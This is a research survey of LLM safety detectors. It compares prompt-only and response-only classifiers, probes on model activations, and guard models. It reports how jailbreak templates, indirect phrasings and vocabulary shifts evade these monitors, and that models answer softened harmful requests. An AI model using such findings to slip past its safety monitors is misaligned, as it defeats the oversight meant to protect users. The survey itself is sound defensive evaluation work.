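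Comparisons of prompt-only and response-only detection depend on what the labeller was allowed to read. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the judge sees only a single response and assigns it one of six labels, such as compliance, refusal or clarification. A response-only detector therefore gets all the information behind that label. In BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, crowd workers instead label a question and its answer as a pair. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that a harmful question with a refusal can count as safe in BeaverTails, while many other datasets treat the intent of the question as relevant to safety. A model that flags such a pair may therefore be right under another dataset's labels even though BeaverTails counts it as an error.

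Under some definitions, the response label cannot be determined from the response alone. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as harmful only if it contains material that is unsafe when considered with the prompt, addresses the prompt, and would really help achieve the prompt's goal. To test whether automatic judges apply the second condition, it places an answer to one harmful request after an unrelated harmful request. The same answer can then count as harmful after its own request and non-harmful after the other, but a detector that never sees the request has to give it the same score both times.

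Many judges that see the request also fail this test. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, scored 0.97 or higher out of 1 for ranking harmful answers above safe ones such as refusals and warnings, but only 0.162 for ranking them above irrelevant answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that such classifiers were not trained to consider relevance. Labels from such a judge would be easier to predict from the response alone than labels that follow the full definition, so a response-only detector would look better than it should.

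### The ceiling for a detector that reads only the prompt

In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, whether a prompt got a harmful response depended heavily on the model. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful response to 509 of the 6,000 prompts. Exactly one model did so for 159 of these prompts, and all seven did for 18. For another 43, all three Gemma models gave harmful responses and no other model did. Larger models were not always safer. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma had the highest rate of harmful responses, at 6.19%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen had the lowest, at 1.5%.

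A text classifier that reads only the prompt has to give the same verdict however the model answers. Let P(harm | prompt) be the share of answers to a prompt that are harmful. The verdict "harmful" is right with that probability, and "harmless" is right with probability 1 − P(harm | prompt). The best choice is whichever is larger, so the highest possible accuracy is

best accuracy = average over prompts of max(P(harm | prompt), 1 − P(harm | prompt))

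If only one of the seven models gives a harmful answer to a prompt, passing the prompt is right for the other six answers, so even the best possible prompt-only classifier passes it and misses the harmful one. If four models give harmful answers, the classifier should flag the prompt, and it will be wrong about the three safe answers. It can avoid errors only on prompts where the seven answers are all harmful or all safe.

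The published counts imply that the highest accuracy a prompt-only classifier could reach on the whole corpus is between about 97.2% and 98.4%, depending on how the failures are spread over the 332 prompts on which two to six models failed. Because harm is so rare, a classifier that calls everything harmless already scores 96.3%. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes the best possible prompt-only detector from one that detects nothing.

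A detector that uses only the prompt text can reach a precision of at most 0.43 if it must catch every harmful response in this corpus. To do so, it has to flag all 509 prompts that led to at least one harmful response. Those prompts also led to about 2,000 safe responses, which it would flag along with the 1,535 harmful ones.

The accuracy formula counts a missed harmful answer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is worse, it can make sense to flag a prompt that will probably get a safe answer. For the prompt with one failure in seven, flagging leads to a false alarm six times in seven, and passing leads to a miss one time in seven, so flagging is better if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who blocks a request that most models would refuse anyway may be giving misses more weight in this way.

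Knowing which model will answer raises the maximum accuracy a prompt classifier can reach. For the 43 prompts on which only the Gemma models failed, the best verdict from the prompt alone is "harmless", which is right for four of the seven models. A classifier that also knew the model could be right for all seven. A probe on the prompt activations might capture the same information.

Even for a single model, the ceiling is below 100%, for plain requests as well as for the jailbreaks that Chang and colleagues sampled repeatedly. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). A judge classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18.4% and 27.7% of the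 prompts got more than one verdict.

Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that fall into its most common category. Its average over prompts is the ceiling formula applied to three categories instead of two. This average ranges from 0.938 for the two Qwen models to 0.965 for Gemma 3, so a prompt-only classifier could predict at best about 94% to 96% of the verdicts. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because a sample of 20 tends to overstate the share of the most common category. For comparison, always predicting a refusal would be right 78.5% to 92.5% of the time.

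The accuracy ceiling also depends on how harm is defined, even when the prompt and responses stay the same. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. If only full answers count as harmful, the best single verdict is "harmless", which is correct for 12 of the 20 responses (0.60). If partial answers count as well, the best verdict is "harmful", which is correct for 17 of the 20 (0.85).

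### Withholding the response from trained classifiers

Mishra and colleagues tested five classifiers on response labels, both as released and after fine-tuning on 29,710 of their own pairs. Two were guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Two were smaller detectors of prompt attacks, Prompt-Guard-2 and ProtectAI's version of DeBERTa-v3. The fifth, LAYA, combines a text encoder with a small decision layer. Of the 6,998 test pairs, 3.56% were harmful, so chance level for AUPRC is about 0.036.

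Before fine-tuning, the two guard models did no better than chance at predicting harmful responses from the prompt alone, with an AUPRC of 0.037 for Llama Guard and 0.041 for WildGuard. At their default settings, they caught 73% and 84% of the cases with harmful responses, but about 95% of the prompts they flagged were false positives. These guards were trained to recognise requests that are harmful under their own policies, and here flagging such a request counts as a mistake whenever the model answers it safely. A near-chance score on response labels is therefore weak evidence of how well a guard judges prompts.

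The researchers fine-tuned all five classifiers on the prompt and response together, with the right label as the target, and then withheld the response at test time.

| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |
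| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |

Four of the classifiers reached an AUPRC of 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, at least ten times chance. So the prompt helps a trained classifier predict which conversations will end in harm. Adding the response raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.71. From the prompt alone, more than half of the conversations these classifiers flagged were safe, even though the researchers had chosen a separate threshold for the prompt-only test.

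Llama Guard did best of the five classifiers when it saw the response, but hardly better than chance when it saw only the prompt. The other four found useful information in the same prompts, so Llama Guard had apparently learned to rely on the response. Mishra and colleagues note that a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but they did not train one. The gap between the columns may therefore overstate how much the response adds for all five classifiers.

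The prompt-only scores could also be too high because the training and test sets draw on the same sources, although they share no prompts. AdvBench supplied only malicious prompts, and Chatbot Arena, a collection of ordinary user requests, supplied only benign ones. A classifier could score higher by recognising the style of a source whose prompts often led to harm, and it would lose that advantage on real traffic.

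The study also tests partial responses, but always together with the prompt. Without a test on the response alone, the results can't show whether a classifier given both inputs compares the response with the prompt or uses only the response.

### Tests that read the response alone

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests classifiers on the prompt alone, the response alone, and both together. Four pretrained encoders, two sentence-embedding models and two small Qwen models, turn each text into a vector. The score is the vector's cosine similarity to the average safe example minus its similarity to the average unsafe one. None of the encoders generated the responses, so these are text classifiers, not probes on a monitored model. For all three inputs, the labels describe the safety of the response.

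Kadadekar matched the prompts in two of the three datasets to keep the choice of prompt from revealing the label. The matched BeaverTails set contains only prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers. The matched PKU-SafeRLHF set contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The third dataset, Aegis 2.0, is unmatched, and a panel of language models labeled it. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four encoders.

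| Dataset | Prompt only, before matching | Prompt only, comparison set | Response only, comparison set | Both, comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.679–0.731 | 0.522–0.548 | 0.591–0.622 | 0.558–0.610 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.741–0.831 | 0.500 | 0.670–0.738 | 0.615–0.705 |
| Aegis 2.0 (unmatched) | 0.642–0.670 | 0.621–0.649 | 0.739–0.764 | 0.689–0.769 |

The prompt alone predicted the safety of the response fairly well before matching, but almost not at all afterward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the pairing forces the prompt-only score to exactly 0.5. A classifier given only the response still ranked safe answers above unsafe ones more often than not, so the response contains information about harm that the classifier can't have taken from the topic of the request alone.

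On both matched datasets, every encoder did worse with the prompt and response together than with the response alone. This is probably because the prompt is the same for safe and unsafe answers, so including it adds variation to the vector that is unrelated to the label. An encoder that merges both texts into one vector also has no obvious way to compare the answer with the request. On Aegis, where the prompt helps predict the label, the largest encoder did slightly better with both inputs (0.769) than with the response alone (0.756).

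The response-only scores are modest partly because the scoring rule is simple. A logistic regression on the same response vectors reached 0.632 to 0.695 on BeaverTails and 0.733 to 0.843 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of this performance may come from style, since twelve surface features of the response, such as length, punctuation and use of lists, gave 0.561 and 0.640 on these datasets without any representation of meaning.

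Kadadekar doesn't report response-only scores on the unmatched BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF data. The same encoder's prompt-only score of 0.831 and response-only score of 0.699 can't be compared, because they come from different sets of conversations. Matching also changes the task to telling a harmful answer from a safe one to the same request, while a deployed detector receives many different requests and can legitimately use the fact that some are more likely to end in harm.

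Another test on BeaverTails does not match the prompts. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) classifies conversations by how text embeddings change from token to token. It reaches an F1 of 83.4% with the prompt alone and does better with the response alone. Adding the prompt to the response helps only marginally. The paper takes the prompt-only result as evidence that safe and unsafe prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space. But BeaverTails labels question-answer pairs, so an "unsafe prompt" here is one that got an unsafe answer.

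An F1 of 83.4% is also less impressive than it looks. According to *BeaverTails* (2023), 57.32% of the pairs in the dataset's smaller release and 55.36% in the larger one are unsafe. If the test samples have a similar proportion of unsafe pairs and F1 is calculated for the unsafe class, flagging every conversation would score between 71% and 73%.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, comes close to testing probes on responses alone. It trained one set of probes on responses without their prompts, each placed in a template for judging whether the text is harmful. But at test time, the probes used activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. With maximum pooling, their AUROC was between 0.807 and 0.948 across seven models. On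 six of the seven, they did worse than probes trained with the same template on the full range of examples. The results show that a probe trained on responses can predict harm from earlier parts of the conversation, but not how well it would detect harm from the response alone.

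## What prompt-side detectors respond to: words, format and token position

Probes on prompt activations often classify almost every prompt correctly when the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. To investigate what such probes learn, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained them on the last layer's activation at the last prompt token in seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families (4 to 72 billion parameters). Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one of ordinary prompts, such as Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was consistently above 98%.

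Such a probe may have learned an incidental difference between the two collections, such as the different endings of Chang and colleagues' instructions. If so, it should be less accurate on prompts from other sources.

### From familiar datasets to new ones

Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca plus one of two collections of malicious prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training: Dolly, which contains harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful ones. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models.

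| Malicious training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Each new dataset contains only one class, so the figures for HarmBench and AdvBench are the share of harmful requests that the probes flagged. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the low figures, although it can make that share low even when the ranking is good. In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones, which is worse than flagging the same number of prompts at random.

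Grammar may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to distinguish questions from instructions would separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca very well, but it would classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless.

Changing the layer didn't fix the low accuracy on AdvBench. In three models, probes on the first layer reached 94.2% to 97.9% accuracy on familiar data but 23.3% to 32.5% on AdvBench, where probes on the middle and last layers did only somewhat better. The first layer has done little more than look up a vector for each token and mix those vectors once, so its high accuracy on familiar data suggests that the words alone are enough to separate the two collections.

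Olmo 3 is an open 7-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Near the start of pretraining, when its weights are still close to random, probes separate harmful BeaverTails prompts from Alpaca instructions with a high AUROC. Random weights still turn different tokens into different vectors, so a probe can sort prompts by vocabulary before the model has learned anything about harm. If a probe scores about as well on an untrained copy of a model as on the finished one, its score doesn't show what the model learned.

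### Keeping the wording and removing the harm

Wang and colleagues also trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the same data. It estimates how often each word or short word sequence occurs in malicious and in harmless prompts, then combines these frequencies to classify a new prompt. The comparison covers only familiar data, where the classifier's accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations. This shows that words are enough to classify familiar prompts, but not that the probes rely on them, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different cues.

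In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned prompts should be labeled harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased them, keeping their meaning but changing the sentence pattern. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless class.

| Model | Source of prompts | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
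|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probe's 20.6% accuracy on cleaned prompts means that it classified 79.4% of these harmless requests as malicious. With two other malicious datasets, and with Dolly in place of Alpaca, accuracy on cleaned prompts stayed between 8.0% and 37.0%. The probes evidently responded to the form of the requests. Fragments of the original vocabulary may also have contributed, because GPT-4o was instructed to use replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

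The recovery on paraphrased prompts is weaker evidence, because a probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as harmless would also get these prompts right. The results on new datasets suggest that the probes tend to do this. Paraphrasing harmful prompts in the same way would help to decide between the explanations. If a probe still flagged the harmful paraphrases while passing the harmless ones, it would be responding to harm.

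The training data contained no harmless prompts that looked like malicious ones, so training did not penalize the probes for relying on form. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench requests and on at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. The models did far better than the probes did on new datasets, although they were not asked to judge the cleaned prompts.

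XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution, tests vocabulary rather than form. Its safe prompts contain alarming words, as in the question about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts, but they give no breakdown by model or training set.

### How far word counts alone can go

A common text-only baseline is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It turns a prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. In its basic form, the number for word w in prompt d is

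tf-idf(w, d) = (count of w in d) × ln(N / n_w)

Here N is the number of prompts in the training data, and n_w is the number that contain the word w. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 prompts contain "the" and 10 contain "bomb". Each occurrence of "the" has a weight of ln(1,000/900) = 0.11, and each occurrence of "bomb" has a weight of ln(1,000/10) = 4.6. A logistic regression on these numbers works like a linear probe, except that its inputs are weighted word counts instead of activations.

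In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a classifier on single words and adjacent word pairs. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real user messages to a chatbot, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.98 for jailbreaks. Their probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.976 for toxicity and 0.974 for jailbreaks, so on jailbreaks they were no better than the word classifier. Even with only 25 labelled training examples, the word classifier averaged 0.84 on jailbreaks.

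Lee and Kondor then made the test harder in two ways. One version removes every test example containing any of the 50 words most useful to the TF-IDF classifier. The other balances the test set so that positive and negative examples have similar vocabularies. The probes in the table come from the 7-billion-parameter model, and Lee and Kondor transferred them to a smaller Qwen model without using any labels from it.

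| Label | Classifier | Ordinary test | Telling words removed | Vocabulary matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Transferred probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreak | TF-IDF | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
| Jailbreak | Transferred probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Moderation | Transferred probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |

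On toxicity, the probe's AUROC lead over word counts grows from 0.05 on the ordinary test to 0.15 with matched vocabulary, so the probe must use something besides individual words. On the moderation label, word counts do better on the ordinary test and the probe does better on the harder ones, though with wide error margins. On jailbreaks, word counts stay ahead. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 telling words, so removing prompts with those words left no positive examples for calculating an AUROC.

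Removing the telling words is a harsher test for TF-IDF than for the probe, because the researchers chose words that the TF-IDF classifier relied on. A fair comparison would also remove the examples that the probe classifies most easily. The transfer, however, puts the probe at a disadvantage, since a probe trained directly on the smaller model might have done better than one carried over from another model.

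The choice of harmless prompts largely determines how well words alone can separate them from harmful ones. According to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), TF-IDF separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, which leaves a probe almost no room to improve. On a more closely matched set of prompts, the TF-IDF baseline falls to between 0.834 and 0.846. A probe score of 0.90 on the matched set is therefore stronger evidence that the probe detects something beyond word choice than a score of 0.99 on AdvBench and Alpaca.

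### Why matched prompts and new sources change the verdict

Suppose a probe adds 3 points for an alarming word and 1 point for a harmful purpose, and flags any prompt that scores above 2. With an alarming word, a harmful request scores 4 and a harmless one scores 3, so the probe flags both. Without the word, they score 1 and 0, so it flags neither.

The same probe can perform very differently depending on which prompts the test contains. In an ordinary benchmark, harmful requests use alarming words and score 4, while harmless ones use bland words and score 0. The AUROC is 1.0 and the threshold makes no mistakes. If the harmless prompts contain the same alarming words, they score 3. The AUROC is still 1.0, but the probe now flags every harmless prompt. In a new dataset where harmful requests use bland words and harmless ones use alarming words, the harmful requests score 1 and the harmless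 ones score 3. The AUROC falls to 0 because every harmless prompt scores higher than every harmful one.

Matching the vocabulary removes one cue, but prompts written by the same people to the same recipe can share others. Testing on a source not used in training shows whether the probe depends on those. A probe can pass a vocabulary-matched test and do much worse on a new source, as Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* with probes on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants.

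Tsatsos trained and tested the probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts written to contrast with them. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. The probes averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, with no template tokens added. Each test held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts, or two types if they shared the same counterparts. A classifier therefore couldn't succeed by memorising which uses of "kill" were safe.

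Tsatsos next trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark for excessive refusal. The probes had to distinguish 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process judged safe. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, was trained on the same data as the probes.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
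|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text-only classifier in every held-out group for every model. Prompt length alone scored 0.508, almost exactly chance. On OR-Bench, the Llama probe's lead shrank to 0.03, within the margin of error, while the largest Qwen model kept a lead of 0.20. The activations contain some information about harm that the text-only classifiers miss, but much of what the probes learned was specific to XSTest.

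These results fit those of Wang and colleagues better than they seem to. Tsatsos trained probes on data in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, so the probes could gain little by relying on those words. Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary collections, where relying on them does help. The two studies also measure performance on XSTest differently, one by AUROC and the other by false-positive rate.

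The threshold remained a problem for Tsatsos too. At the default threshold of 50% estimated probability of harm, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the safe prompts that sound harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because those scored lower overall. An operator who sets a threshold on one dataset could therefore miss most harmful requests from another.

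A more varied training set can help a probe stay accurate on new data. When McKenzie and colleagues built the training set for their high-stakes probes, they found that asking directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples produced texts that relied too much on particular words. They instead had GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages about each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, mental-health posts and requests to use software tools. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, kept a high AUROC on these datasets. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the results further.

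That is evidence that probes don't always collapse outside their training data, but it doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the labels reflect how serious the situation is, not how harmful the request is, and some of the test conversations include several speakers' turns. GPT-4o also labeled both the training and test data and discarded ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier than judging real traffic. The probes may still rely heavily on particular words in some datasets. On a set of medical dialogues, probes that keep only the highest-scoring token did almost as well as those that average over all tokens, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes there may depend on specific words.

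### When the last token misses the request

A probe that has learned a useful cue can still miss it if applied at the wrong token. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studied probes modelled on SafeSwitch, a safety system that activates a refusal component only if a probe at the last prompt token flags the request, so a miss at that token lets the request through. Doda trained the probes for Mistral and OLMo 3 on plain harmful and harmless prompts and used SafeSwitch's published probe for Llama 3.1. Doda then tested the probes on harmful requests from SorryBench, presenting each request both in plain form and inside jailbreak templates.

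The probes flagged about 95% of the plain requests in all three models. When the same requests were inside the templates, the probes flagged 72.2% for Llama, 86.9% for Mistral and 63.6% for OLMo 3. They also flagged 23.0% to 36.0% of safe XSTest prompts, so lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would raise an already high false-alarm rate.

Unfamiliar data alone can't explain the misses, because the same probes caught 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench requests and 96.2% to 100.0% of HarmBench requests. On the same Llama model, the probes of Wang and colleagues caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench requests and 29.0% of HarmBench requests. Both studies read only the last token, so that choice can't explain the lower rates Wang and colleagues found. Their training data is a more likely cause.

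Doda also compared missed jailbreaks with harmless prompts at the last token. Each probe first reduces the activation to 64 numbers, so only differences along certain directions affect its output. The average difference between plain harmful and harmless training prompts has 9.0% to 12.6% of its squared length in those directions. For missed jailbreaks, the share is only 2.4% to 3.5%, compared with about 1.6% (64/4,096) for a random direction among the 4,096 numbers of a Llama activation. Missed jailbreaks therefore differ from harmless prompts mostly in ways that the probe cannot detect.

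Widening the probe did not reliably improve detection. When Doda widened it from 64 to 1,024 numbers, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo 3. A wider probe can pick up more directions, but training on plain requests does little to make it use the ones that matter for jailbreaks.

Doda then applied each probe at every token of the prompt. Doda also searched for the original request's tokens in the jailbreaks that the probes had missed at the last token, and found them in 87 of 250 prompts for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo 3. In all of the prompts where the request was found, the probe's score passed the threshold of 0.5 somewhere within it. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

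Safe prompts show nearly the same pattern as jailbreaks, with a high score at some earlier token and a much lower one at the last token. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects a harmful request and the signal then fades. On XSTest, Llama's highest score averaged 0.998 and its last-token score averaged 0.229. Taking the maximum over all tokens flagged every jailbreak and also every safe XSTest prompt, in all three models. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so training did not keep their scores low at other positions, and a high score in the middle of a prompt is poor evidence of harm.

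The drop at the end is also partly a result of how Doda selected the prompts. Missed jailbreaks have a low last-token score by definition, so any that scored high earlier must show a fall. Plain harmful requests have last-token averages between 0.889 and 0.996, so the jailbreak templates do change the probe's score at the end. If that token belongs to the chat template, the change may reflect the model's weaker tendency to refuse as well as a weaker signal of harm.

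### Scoring the whole sequence of activations

To use the earlier tokens without taking a maximum, Doda modeled how activations change over the course of a prompt. Doda first used principal component analysis to reduce each token's activation to 64 numbers, keeping the directions along which the training activations vary most. Doda then fitted two hidden Markov models to these sequences, one for harmful training prompts and one for harmless ones. A hidden Markov model assumes that each token belongs to one of a few unobserved states (two here). Each state has its own typical range of activations, and the probabilities of switching between states from one token to the next are fixed.

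A new prompt gets a score according to which of the two models makes its sequence of activations more probable:

s = [log p_harm(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z_1, …, z_T)] / T

Here z_t is the reduced activation at token t, and T is the number of tokens in the user's text. If the two log-probabilities for a 50-token prompt are −4,000 and −4,100, the score is 100/50 = 2, which favours harmful. Dividing by T keeps a long prompt from getting an extreme score just because it has more tokens. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts, with no jailbreaks or XSTest prompts.

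| Model | Jailbreaks flagged, last token | Jailbreaks flagged, whole sequence | Safe XSTest flagged, last token | Safe XSTest flagged, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model flagged 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe missed for Llama, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo 3. It also raised fewer false alarms on XSTest, so the gain did not come from simply flagging more prompts. Doda presents the model as a way to diagnose the failures of last-token probes, not as a finished detector.

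The model might be responding to the jailbreak templates rather than the harmful requests inside them, since all the jailbreaks use templates and the XSTest prompts don't. Placing harmless requests in the same templates would test this. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt might accept alarms on such prompts, but those alarms would be errors if prompts are labeled by the request they contain.

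Prompt length could also contribute. Longer XSTest prompts tended to get higher harm scores, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Among the jailbreaks, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.29. These correlations were calculated within each set, so they don't measure how much the difference in length between the sets affected the comparison. Doda leaves jailbreaks of controlled length to future work.

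It is also unclear whether token order matters. The sequence model combines evidence from the user's whole text, but a probe trained on the average activation would also do this. Doda compares the sequence model with the last token and the maximum, but not with such a probe. If that probe did equally well, the improvement would come from using more of the prompt, not from following how the activations change.

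## Prompt-side detectors on the requests a model actually answers

Missing a harmful prompt does damage only if the model answers it. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other ten. A detector that flags only the 90 refused requests has a recall of 0.9 but stops no harmful answers, while one that flags only the other ten has a recall of 0.1 and stops all of them. Flagging a request that the model would refuse can still help an operator find users who keep sending harmful requests, but it doesn't make the answers safer. To measure what a detector adds to the model's own refusals, researchers have to identify the requests the model answers and calculate recall on those separately.

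### The case for reading only the prompt

Screening the inputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a separate guard model, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% to the computing cost, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The team, at Anthropic, tried to reduce that cost by reusing activations that the main model computes anyway. They chose detectors that read only the prompt because these receive the same text as the main model and can therefore share its computation. Another reason was that prompts account for the vast majority of the tokens the system processes.

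The detectors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, and compared with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. The costs below are illustrative because the true figures depend on confidential details of the models.

| Detector | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean of all tokens | 0.1% | worse than a dedicated classifier costing 0.6% |
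| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | between dedicated classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | between dedicated classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | similar to a dedicated classifier costing 25% |

The moving-average probe keeps a running score m as it goes through the prompt:

m_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1)

Here s_t is the probe's score at token t, between 0 and 1, and the prompt's final score is the highest m_t. If all other tokens score 0, a single token at 0.9 gives a final score of 0.45, and three such tokens in a row give 0.79. A short harmful passage can therefore raise an alarm in a long prompt, but one stray token affects the final score less than it would under maximum pooling.

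A small probe can also select which prompts to send to a larger classifier. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the large classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, screening harmless prompts takes 5.1% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. However, if an attacker writes a prompt that the probe wrongly scores as harmless, the prompt never reaches the stronger classifier.

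These results show that prompt probes can work well for the compute they use, but not that they catch the harmful prompts a model answers. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts are dangerous biology questions in various disguises. Another 2,500 come from red-teamers and drew a harmful response, according to a classifier that read the output. The negatives are harmless prompts, not failed jailbreaks, so a detector could do well without telling successful attacks from failed ones. The red-teamers attacked Claude 3.5 models, but the probes read the activations of a Claude 3 Sonnet model, so they could not detect the attacked model's inclination to answer. The red-teamers also did not know about these probes, which might do worse against attacks designed to evade them.

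### Recall on refused and answered requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, splits recall by how the model responds. The study uses 647 harmful requests from three safety benchmarks, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which state the same aim increasingly openly. An indirect version may, for example, pose the request as a hypothetical or give it a harmless pretext. One version keeps the benchmark's wording, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Two language models checked that the intent was the same and that each version was clearly more explicit than the one before it.

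Two people also reviewed 100 sets of three versions. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons with the indirect versions are therefore the most reliable.

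Karne had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, respond eight times to each version and counted the version as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions (52.6%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 12 of the blunt ones (1.9%). For 344 requests, it never complied with the blunt version but did comply with a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request, so in most cases the model was not just answering a milder question.

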